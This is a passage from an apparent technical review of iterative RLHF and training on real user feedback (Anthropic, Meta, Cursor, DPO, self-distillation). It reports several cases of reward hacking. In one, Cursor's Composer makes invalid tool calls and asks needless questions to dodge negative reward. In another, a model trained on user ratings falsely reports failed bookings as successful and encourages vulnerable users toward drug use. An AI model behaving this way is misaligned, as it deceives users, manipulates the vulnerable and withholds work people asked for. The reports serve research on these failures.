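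The resulting policy, with 1.3 billion weights, beat the human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons, while a supervised model ten times its size beat them in 43%. Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models than the 2019 project, trained labelers more closely and revised their procedures along the way, so it is unclear how much of the result came from working in batches or from any particular round.

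### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues had labelers chat with a 52-billion-parameter model and choose between two replies at each turn. The researchers collected the data in three stages, each with better models than the last.

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several replies, usually 16, as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
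| RLHF policies, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

The weekly stage averaged about 4,400 new comparisons a week, a small addition to the pool. Each week, the team combined the new comparisons with all the old ones and trained new reward models and policies instead of continuing to train the previous week's. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike, which makes comparisons between them less useful. The team therefore showed labelers answers from several policies at once, taken from different weeks and points in training.

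Labelers clearly preferred the final models to ones trained without the weekly data. But the final models were also trained on about 20% more data, with better settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained one policy using 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's replies, and another using the same number drawn equally from all three stages. Labelers clearly preferred the policy trained with data from all three stages.

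This is good evidence that comparing two strong replies can be more useful than comparing two weak ones. It is weaker evidence for updating every week, because a third of the winning mixture came from the middle stage, which involved no RLHF policies. The researchers also think their labelers probably improved during the project, which would have favoured the later data. Overoptimisation continued even with weekly updates, since labelers' preferences still did not match the reward models' predictions.

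### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta worked on a much larger scale, collecting 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches (*Llama 2*, 2023). In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert counts 14 stages of collection, which would average about 100,000 comparisons each. Meta used the comparisons to train five successive versions of its chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Before each new version, it collected comparisons of the latest models' answers to keep the reward model up to date.

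Meta kept every comparison in the pool, including those from public datasets that compared other companies' models. It found no sign that the public data did harm, and hoped it would make the reward model harder to exploit. Meta also set aside 1,000 comparisons from every batch for testing. On the helpfulness tests, the final reward model picked the labeler's choice 81% of the time when the labeler had called one answer significantly better, but only 55% of the time when the labeler saw almost no difference. As successive versions improve and their answers get closer in quality, more of the comparisons are likely to be difficult.

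For each of the first four versions, the largest model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned on that answer as if a person had written it. For V3, Meta took these answers only from V2, and V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems, an example of forgetting. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training set and reports, without giving figures, that this solved the problem. It began using PPO only after V4, applying it on top of this procedure.

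*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new comparisons and new examples for supervised fine-tuning. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons available but gave the policy only the latest batches. It trained the policy by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on the comparisons themselves and doesn't need a reward model's score. For a preferred answer $a$ and a rejected answer $b$ to request $x$, the DPO loss is

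$$
-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(b \mid x)}{\pi_0(b \mid x)}\Big]\Big),
$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy stays near the reference. The formula has the same shape as the reward model's loss, with the change in an answer's probability in place of its score. Training makes $a$ more likely relative to $b$.

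This may explain why Meta treated old comparisons differently for the reward model and for DPO. A reward model has to rank many kinds of answer, so old examples still help by widening the range it is trained on. DPO directly changes the probabilities of the answers in the data. If the current policy would almost never write either answer in a comparison, changing their probabilities has little effect on the answers it does write.

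Less is public about newer models. Lambert says that as of 2026 no developer has released an open model with its full human preference data and collection methods, and that nobody outside the laboratories knows how they balance human and AI judgments for their latest models. He describes a typical small contract as six weekly deliveries. The first weeks are mostly for calibration, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. A team without a working training pipeline may see no improvement, but the contract still requires it to collect judgments of a model it has little confidence in.

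### Which answers to label

Feedback is on-policy if it concerns outputs from the version of the model being trained. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for data from the current family of models. Under the strict definition, even weekly batches are slightly off-policy, because the model starts to change as soon as training on them begins.

In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters which model writes the answers being compared. They ran three rounds with a Llama 3 model of 8 billion weights, using a reward model in place of the labelers. In one arrangement, both answers in each comparison came from the current policy. In the other, one came from the previous round's policy and one from the model before any rounds. Using the current policy's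 answers led to a slightly higher final win rate, 92.5% against 91.7%, and a clearly higher average score from the simulated judge, 0.21 against −2.63. An answer from the original model usually loses to one from a trained policy, so comparing them adds little information. Because the experiment changed the source of both answers at once, its results don't show how much harm comes from using answers that are one round old.

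The results for ordinary DPO, the baseline, also include a measured gain for each round. The win rates are apparently against the starting model.

| Test (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, prompts like those in training | – | 62.4 | 66.6 | 72.5 |
| Win rate, varied prompts | – | 78.1 | 87.1 | 91.2 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 53.5 | 56.2 | 57.7 | 59.6 |
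| GSM8K, school mathematics | 71.8 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 77.4 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 32.4 | 32.8 | 30.8 | 31.2 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 62.6 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 63.1 |

Almost all the improvement in mathematics came in the first round, while the win rates kept rising in later rounds. Knowledge of science and other subjects barely changed or fell slightly. The same simulated judge chose between answers in training and decided the win rates, so the win rates measure how well the policy learned to satisfy that judge.

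### What to carry over from earlier rounds

Real programmes usually change several things between rounds, which makes it hard to evaluate each decision separately. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied three of these decisions in a simulation small enough to repeat, running most arrangements eight times. They took instructions from AlpacaFarm, a framework for research on human feedback. A reward model with 7 billion weights, which they call the gold model, took the place of human labelers. The policy had 410 million weights, and the reward models trained on the gold model's choices had 70 million.

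In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained a policy with PPO. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could see when the policy's reward kept rising but its true quality did not.

After one round, once the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model passed about 200, its gold score collapsed and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept a positive score at similar divergences, and the gap between the trained reward model and the gold model had narrowed. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The logarithm in the earlier formula also predicts shrinking gains, of 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 units for the second,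 third and fourth rounds. The match is only loose because the formula assumes that each round continues from the last, whereas these policies restarted from the supervised model.

Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. By round four that meant 4,000 comparisons, while the alternatives used 1,000, either the newest ones or a sample from every round, so some of the advantage must come from quantity. But a reward model trained on only the newest 1,000 also did much better than the first round's model, which was trained on the same number, so judgments of fresh answers help too.

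Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the old reward models with the new one by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their weights. With the small reward models, averaging scores or weights was not clearly better than using the newest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, using the average or lowest score gave results close to those from pooling the comparison data. Both methods require running every old reward model during policy training, so pooling the data seems simpler while the dataset is small.

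**Starting weights.** In each round, the policy could restart from the supervised model, continue from the latest policy, or start from a weighted average of the latest policy and the weights from which that policy had started. Restarting was the most reliable. If a policy learns to exploit an error in the reward model, restarting removes the learned behaviour, but the judgments of its answers stay in the data pool and help correct the next reward model. Policies that continued from the previous round could not recover once they had overoptimised, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Prolonged training had made their answers less varied, which left PPO with few alternatives to reinforce. Averaging gave steady improvement but did not match restarting, and the worst runs did not recover.

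Restarting also discards useful learning. Each policy has to relearn in 6,000 training steps what its predecessors had learned, so no policy can build on a long series of successful rounds. Averaging did benefit from the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that it could match or overtake restarting after more rounds. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a related compromise, in which each DPO round uses a merger of the current and earlier policies as its reference model.

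The simulation's main limits are its small models and its judge, whose preferences never change. Human labelers disagree, get tired and may revise their standards as the answers improve. Still, the method that worked best in the simulation, which pooled comparisons, trained new reward models and restarted the policies, is close to what Bai and colleagues had used with human labelers.

### How often to update

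*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) gives the usual reason for collecting large batches and updating rarely, which is that updating a language model is expensive. Pooling data across rounds adds to the expense. If a developer divides a dataset into $K$ equal rounds and, after each one, retrains the reward model from scratch on everything collected so far, training processes $(K+1)/2$ times as many comparisons as a single run on the full dataset. Eight rounds mean 4.5 times as many, and sixteen mean 8.5 times.

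In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind looked for a way to update often without this expense. They started with a supervised Gemma model of 9 billion weights. To simulate people choosing between answers, they used a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They used each of 200,000 training prompts for one comparison, in batches of 64, and compared four procedures.

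In offline RLHF, all the comparisons concern answers from the starting model. The researchers train one reward model on them, then one policy.

Periodic RLHF is the procedure most like the programmes at Anthropic and Meta. In each round, the researchers collect 400 batches of 64 labelled comparisons from the latest policy, train a reward model on all the comparisons so far, and train a policy again from the original weights. Each round uses 25,600 labels, so 200,000 labels are enough for about eight rounds.

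Online RLHF updates both models slightly after every batch, which allows about 3,125 updates with the same labels. Neither model ever restarts. The KL penalty holds the policy near a moving average of its own recent weights, so the reference model moves along with it. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got rapidly worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the signal that tells the policy how strongly to reinforce an answer $y$ that was compared with $y'$:

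$$
P(y \text{ beats } y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon
$$

$P$ is the reward model's prediction. Without $\varepsilon$, an answer with a 70% chance of winning gets a signal of 0.2 and its rival gets −0.2, so the two cancel out. A small positive $\varepsilon$, called an affirmative nudge, makes the sum of the two signals slightly positive. In the paper's experiments, the nudge prevented the collapse and gave better results than lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version.

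Information-directed exploration adds a method for choosing which answers to compare. The policy generates 16 answers to a prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. One hundred small networks, attached to the reward model and trained from different starting points, each predict the winner of every pair. The system then requests a judgment of the pair on which their predictions vary most. For example, one prompt was to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

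All three alternatives did much better than offline RLHF. With information-directed exploration, fewer than 20,000 labels gave the same win rate against the starting model as 200,000 labels did offline. This tenfold reduction was measured against a single round on the starting model's answers, so a developer who already runs eight rounds should expect a smaller one. The figure also combines the effects of frequent updates, the nudge and the choice of pairs.

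The paper's thousandfold reduction in labels is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve $w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(n/c)^{-s}$ to the win rates after $n$ labels, with separate constants $c$ and $s$ for each procedure. They then extended the curves to predict that one million labels with exploration would match one billion offline labels, 5,000 times as many as they had tested.

Small errors in the curves would greatly change the projected saving. The two savings imply that $s$ is about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline training, but if the true ratio were 1.8, the projected saving at one million labels would be about 230-fold. The curves also assume that both procedures would eventually win every comparison, which a model of fixed size may never do.

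A simulated judge answers immediately and always applies the same standard. With human labelers, each of 3,125 updates would have to wait for 64 judgments, and there would be little opportunity to check them before they affected the policy. Ziegler and colleagues gave up continuous collection for similar reasons after only 19 retrainings in a run. A popular product might collect judgments quickly enough from its users, but it would still have to find out which of them to trust.

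## Using feedback from real users

Users of a popular product can supply judgments much faster than labelers can. The code editor company Cursor has a model called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In 2022, Anthropic's labelers provided only a few thousand comparisons a week.

Unlike a labeler, a user normally sees only one answer and says nothing about its quality, so the developer has to infer the user's opinion of it from what the user does next.

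### How often users react

Users rarely rate a chatbot's messages. In Meta's chatbot, people can hold down on a message and add a heart, called a Love reaction, but only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*).

Written replies are more common. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat. About 27% started a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 27% returned to an earlier request with feedback on the answer, 5% repeated a request without adding anything, and 1% praised the answer.

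A smaller manual count had similar results. For *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), one researcher read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from a site where people compare chatbots, and found feedback in 77 of them. Of the 101 pieces of feedback, 37 repeated or rephrased the request, 24 asked for clarification, 18 corrected the model, 13 said it was wrong without correcting it, and 9 were positive. All 223 conversations had several turns. The share containing feedback is lower among conversations in general, because many people ask one question and leave.

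The people who reply are not a random sample of users. In WildChat, feedback makes up 83% of user messages after the fifth turn, so a developer who trains on replies learns mainly from people who kept trying and gets no feedback from those who gave up after one bad answer.

Finding the feedback is also difficult. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user reply in about 100 conversations and then had GPT-4o-mini do the same. With their best prompt, the model found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it marked as feedback were not feedback. Jin and colleagues used a stronger model, but their percentages probably contain errors of the same kind.

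### What silence means

Some signals record only approval. A user who copies an answer into a document probably liked it, but a user who doesn't copy it may have liked it too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat copying as the product of two things. If $p$ is the probability that a user likes an answer and $t$ is the probability that a user who likes it will copy it, then

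$$
P(\text{copied}) = p\,t, \qquad P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{p\,(1-t)}{1-p\,t}.
$$

Suppose users like 80% of a chatbot's factual answers and 80% of its conversational ones. They copy half of the factual answers they like, but only 2% of the conversational answers they like. They then copy 40% of all factual answers and 1.6% of all conversational ones. A reward model that counts every uncopied answer as bad would learn that factual answers are 25 times better, although users like both equally. It would also be wrong about most uncopied answers, since users liked 67% of the factual ones and 80% of the conversational ones.

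The proposed remedy is to train one model to estimate $p$ and another to estimate $t$, then use both to estimate the probability that each uncopied answer was good. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that this removes the bias if the estimates of $p$ and $t$ are correct. This condition is hard to meet because copying data determine only the product $pt$. An answer that people like but seldom copy can produce the same data as one that people seldom like but always copy when they do. The experiments used datasets with explicit ratings and simulated which users acted, so they don't show how well the method would distinguish these cases with real users.

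Developers can avoid much of the problem by choosing a signal that records rejection as well as approval.

### Accepted suggestions in Cursor Tab

When Tab shows a suggestion, the programmer either presses a key to accept it or keeps typing. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used a separate filter in 2022 that calculated a score from 11 features of the situation and hid the suggestion if the score was below 15%. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor trained the Tab model itself to avoid unwanted suggestions.

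Their simplified example gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$
0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25.
$$

Showing the suggestion is better than showing nothing only when $p$ is above 25%. A developer can set any other threshold $\tau$ by using a reward of $1-\tau$ for acceptance and $-\tau$ for rejection. The model never has to output its estimate of $p$, because training favours whichever choice has the higher expected reward. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

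Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, a family of methods that includes PPO. In its basic form, the direction in which to change the weights $\phi$ is

$$
\nabla_\phi J = E\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a \mid s)\big],
$$

where $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is what the model does (make a particular suggestion or none), $R$ is the reward and $J$ is the average reward. Each action becomes more likely in proportion to its reward. The average has to be over actions chosen by the current model, so the formula needs on-policy data. Cursor therefore releases the updated model to users and collects new reactions before the next step. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

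The company reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the number accepted hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The benefit came almost entirely from showing programmers fewer suggestions they would have rejected, which is what the reward was meant to achieve. These figures don't measure whether the accepted code was any better, because a programmer can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later.

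### Kept edits and complaints in Cursor Composer

Composer, Cursor's model for larger programming tasks, edits files and runs commands. Cursor can observe whether Composer's edits stay in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Both are better evidence of quality than a single keystroke. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on these reactions.

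Developers mostly train coding models on simulated tasks. A simulated computer can be very realistic, but a simulated user is much less so, and training on real use removes that source of error. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their interactions.
2. Software in the editor and on Cursor's servers converts the users' responses into rewards.
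3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor tests the new version for significant regressions, partly on its own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so the data is almost entirely on-policy. The signal is still noisy, and training needs large batches to make progress, which would be a serious obstacle for a product with few users.

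Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These are also the company's own figures, and it gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The changes are small, but many can accumulate because the cycle is so short.

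Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work, a failure called reward hacking. One involved tool calls, which Composer uses to take actions such as reading a file. Failed tasks received a negative reward, but Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so those examples received no reward. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping examples with invalid calls and giving them a negative reward.

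Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward couldn't penalise Composer for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged needless ones, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

In both cases, the model learned to get zero reward instead of a likely negative one. Tab can do the same by design, because it should show nothing when a suggestion would probably annoy the programmer. But a Composer user has asked for work, so avoiding it should usually count as a failure.

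Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people with work to do notice when a model isn't helping. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model. The two hacks occurred because the reward didn't capture this. Cursor detected that Composer was asking needless questions by tracking how often it edited code.

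Composer's users now usually respond within an hour of an edit. As coding models take on longer jobs, users may return only every few hours. Cursor would then receive fewer reactions, but each would concern a finished result and should be easier to interpret.

### Love reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Love reactions. They chose this signal partly because it correlated with continued use of the chatbot. When the share of a new user's first-day messages with a Love reaction was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For a thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may be more likely both to react and to come back.

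The researchers built a reward model, P[Love], from a smaller Llama 3 model. It takes up to ten turns of conversation and an answer, and estimates the probability that the answer will get a heart. They trained it on a million examples, and raised the share with hearts from 0.1% to 10% so that it would have enough of them to learn from. It scored an answer with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time.

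These examples come from separate conversations, so the reward model's training data never includes a better and a worse answer to the same request. To measure the effect, Han and colleagues took a set of ordinary comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair, and trained a reward model on the remaining answers. It was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on full pairs. The noise and bias in users' reactions are probably a bigger problem than the missing comparisons.

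P[Love] also predicted the results of user tests well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love] score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions when Meta tested each version on users. Meta can therefore estimate a new model's effect on Love reactions before any user sees it.

To train the model, Han and colleagues combined P[Love] with two reward models trained on paid annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The model wrote four answers to a prompt, and training favoured the one that the relevant reward model scored highest, with a KL penalty to limit drift. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on P[Love] varied. Meta then tested three versions on users, with at least a million prompts per version.

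| Result | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

An increase of 28% means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 19%. This interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent, even though one person can send many.

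The main change was a more cheerful tone. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The paper's introduction describes the 28% gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score.

The chatbot said "bye" more often after training because P[Love] had learned to associate the word with hearts. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye at every turn, and one trained model answered a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on P[Love] asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues suggest counting the Love score only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness,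 but they didn't test this.

P[Love] also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to compensate. P[Love] was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

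User ratings can reward worse behaviour than ending conversations too early. OpenAI used them in the 2025 update that made GPT-4o too eager to please. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights over several rounds to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. The model learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when its booking tool had failed, because the users gave error messages poor ratings and couldn't see the failure.

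In another experiment, simulated users discussed temptations such as drug use, and only 2% of them gave good ratings for encouragement to give in. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving suitable advice to the rest. Adding safety data to the training barely reduced this behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The vulnerable users were easy to recognise because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real users give fewer clues, but they still reveal a lot about themselves in conversation.

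### Learning from the user's next message

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simple way to turn a user's written reply into a number. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" in the reply count as −1, and words such as "thanks" count for up to +1. The program shrinks the score if the reply has little to do with the previous exchange. The system uses these scores to update stored user profiles and doesn't change the model's weights, but a developer could use them as rewards in fine-tuning. Because each reward is a single number, the model would learn that an answer was bad but not what the user said was wrong with it.

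Jin and colleagues at Meta had a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights rewrite each criticised answer in light of the user's reply, then used DPO to train the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. They also gave it a summary of each user's preferences, drawn from earlier conversations. A judge model compared the results with ChatGPT's original answers, and the Llama model's win rate rose from 32.5% before training to 52.0% after it.

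Most of this gain didn't depend on what users had said. When the model wrote its new answers from the original request alone, without the criticised answer or the user's reply, training still brought the win rate to 46.3%. The researchers also used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the originals, along with other poor examples. Without this filtering, training improved the win rate by only 2.5 points. User replies therefore supplemented the existing reward model but could not replace it, since much of the quality control came from that model.

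*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train a model on users' replies without rewriting its answers or training a reward model. Language models can often correct their answers when given a user's complaint. The method, called self-distillation, uses the model with the user's reply in its context as a teacher for the same model without the reply.

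Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for yes or no only. The program gives the model the original request again, this time with the complaint and a note that it is a future message that should guide the answer. The model doesn't write anything new. The program only checks how probable each token of the old answer has become. For token $y_i$ of an answer to request $x$, followed by the user's message $o$, the training signal is

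$$
A_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).
$$

If the complaint lowers the probability of the token after "YES" from 50% to 5%, the signal is $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. A token that becomes more probable gets a positive signal. The teacher stays fixed during each update. The model being trained never receives the complaint as input, so it has to learn to give the shorter answer from the request alone.

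This approach can identify which parts of an answer are at fault. In one example, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and words such as "Hey" and "Just" receive strongly negative signals. If the user's next message is an unrelated arithmetic problem, the signals are close to zero. Irrelevant user replies therefore do little harm, and nobody has to sort replies into praise and complaints beforehand.

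The researchers tested the method on about 14,000 WildChat conversations. One set came from WildFeedback, a selection of conversations with signs of feedback, and the other was a random sample. The table gives scores for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights.

| Test (%) | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
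| IFEval, explicit instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest and almost disappear on random conversations. But older OpenAI models wrote the answers in these conversations, so the data was entirely off-policy. A company training on its own model's conversations might do better. The model also has to interpret the reply well enough to act as its own teacher. A smaller version of Qwen3 improved by 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about 1 point in mathematics and coding.

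Self-distillation also adapted a model to a single user's preferences. After the model had 50 interactions with a simulated user who wanted short, casual summaries, a judge preferred it to the original more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences were reversed, the model soon adapted. This is some evidence against Friedrich and colleagues' claim that retraining can't serve individuals, although each person would need their own trained weights. This flexibility is also a risk, because the method has no way to separate fair corrections from attempts to train the model into unsafe behaviour.

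The hint can also come from the developer. In training Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor inserted reminders at the point where the model had made a mistake, such as a list of the available tools after it called the wrong one. Training then updated the model for that turn only.

### Evidence for and against raw replies

Liu and colleagues offer the clearest evidence against training on what users say. They took 20,000 answers that users had criticised from each of two collections and had GPT-4o-mini write replacements. For one version, they gave it only the original request. For the other, they added the old answer and the user's complaint. They then fine-tuned Vicuna and Mistral, each with 7 billion weights, on the replacements and tested them on MT-Bench, which contains short questions written for testing, and WildBench, which contains longer, more complex requests from real users.

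| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Including the complaint helped in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons but lowered the WildBench score every time. A likely reason is that complaints often add a requirement that wasn't in the original request. If someone requests a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a model trained to answer the first message with a vegan recipe learns to add requirements the user hasn't stated. Liu and colleagues suggest that this does more harm when a request is already clear and detailed, as WildBench requests tend to be.

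Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. In the LMSYS data, many of these requests came from people who were trying to get round a model's safety rules and praised it when it cooperated. Training directly on praised and criticised answers gave mixed results. On the LMSYS conversations, it reduced Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that user feedback is useful and that the usual tests miss its benefit. They planted errors in good answers, for example by reversing cause and effect, and asked models to improve the answers with and without feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error 95.6% of the time with feedback and 86.3% without it. Qwen3-8B fixed it 77.9% of the time with feedback and 42.7% without it. Simply telling the models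 that something was wrong also helped a little.

The researchers then looked only at cases where the version written with feedback fixed the error and the other did not. A stronger Gemini model, acting as judge, should always have chosen the corrected answer, but for Gemini 3 Flash's answers it did so only 54.6% of the time. The judge tended to miss the same errors that the model had failed to find unaided, and improvements in style also influenced its choices. These weaknesses could affect the results of Liu and colleagues, who also used models as judges.

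The argument is weaker for real conversations. Feedback also raised the rate of fixed problems there, from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. But another model judged whether a problem was fixed by checking whether the new answer followed the feedback, and on real conversations its judgments agreed with a person's only slightly better than chance. When the two disagreed, the model may sometimes have been right. The experiment also involved no training, so it shows only that models can use feedback to repair an answer, not that they can learn from it.

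Other results suggest that replies can be useful in training if developers combine many of them. *WildReward* (2026) reports that reward models with 4 and 8 billion weights, trained on real users' reactions without annotated comparisons, matched or beat conventional ones, including some with 70 billion. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) found that training on what shoppers did improved the recommendations, while training on their corrections made the model better at dealing with their concerns.

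### Limiting what each reply changes

The reply in the vegan recipe example is good evidence of what one person wanted, but not of what everyone who asks for pasta wants. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to check feedback from real conversations, and it classified only 48% as feedback that should apply to all future users with the same question.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) sort feedback by scope before training on it. Their system, SLIFT, uses the model itself to split each reply into separate comments and compare each comment with the original request. Let $V$ be the set of answers that fully satisfy the request, and $V_c$ the answers in $V$ that also satisfy comment $c$.

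- If $V_c = V$, the comment states something every good answer needed anyway, such as a correct fact or a length limit in the request. The system calls this a Fix.
- If $V_c$ contains some of $V$ but not all of it, the comment is an optional refinement, such as a wish for an analogy from cooking. The system calls this a Spec.
- If the comment is unclear, conflicts with the request or asks for something new, such as an unrelated poem, the system labels it Null and doesn't train on it.

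Qwen3-8B labelled 43% of the comments from real conversations as Spec, 38% as Null and 19% as Fix, the label for comments that justify a change to the model's default behaviour.

SLIFT trains a separate LoRA adapter for each useful kind of comment. The Generalist learns from Fix comments by self-distillation, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. It writes a first answer to every request. The Specialist, which learns from Spec comments, reads the request and the first answer, then either leaves the answer alone or gives the Generalist instructions for revising it. The Specialist can therefore learn that a cooking analogy suits some explanations without requesting one for all of them.

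On MemoryBench, a test with simulated users, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation from whole replies raised it only to 49.6. Ministral3-14B rose from 49.8 to 53.2 with SLIFT and fell to 48.7 with self-distillation from whole replies. Training a single adapter on both Fix and Spec comments gave 51.1, so separating the two kinds of comment accounts for part of the gain.

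The Specialist also has to learn when to leave an answer unchanged. After training on real conversations, Ministral3-14B scored 69.7% on following explicit instructions. Without the training examples that called for no change, it scored 57.6%, probably because unnecessary revisions broke instructions that the first answer had followed.

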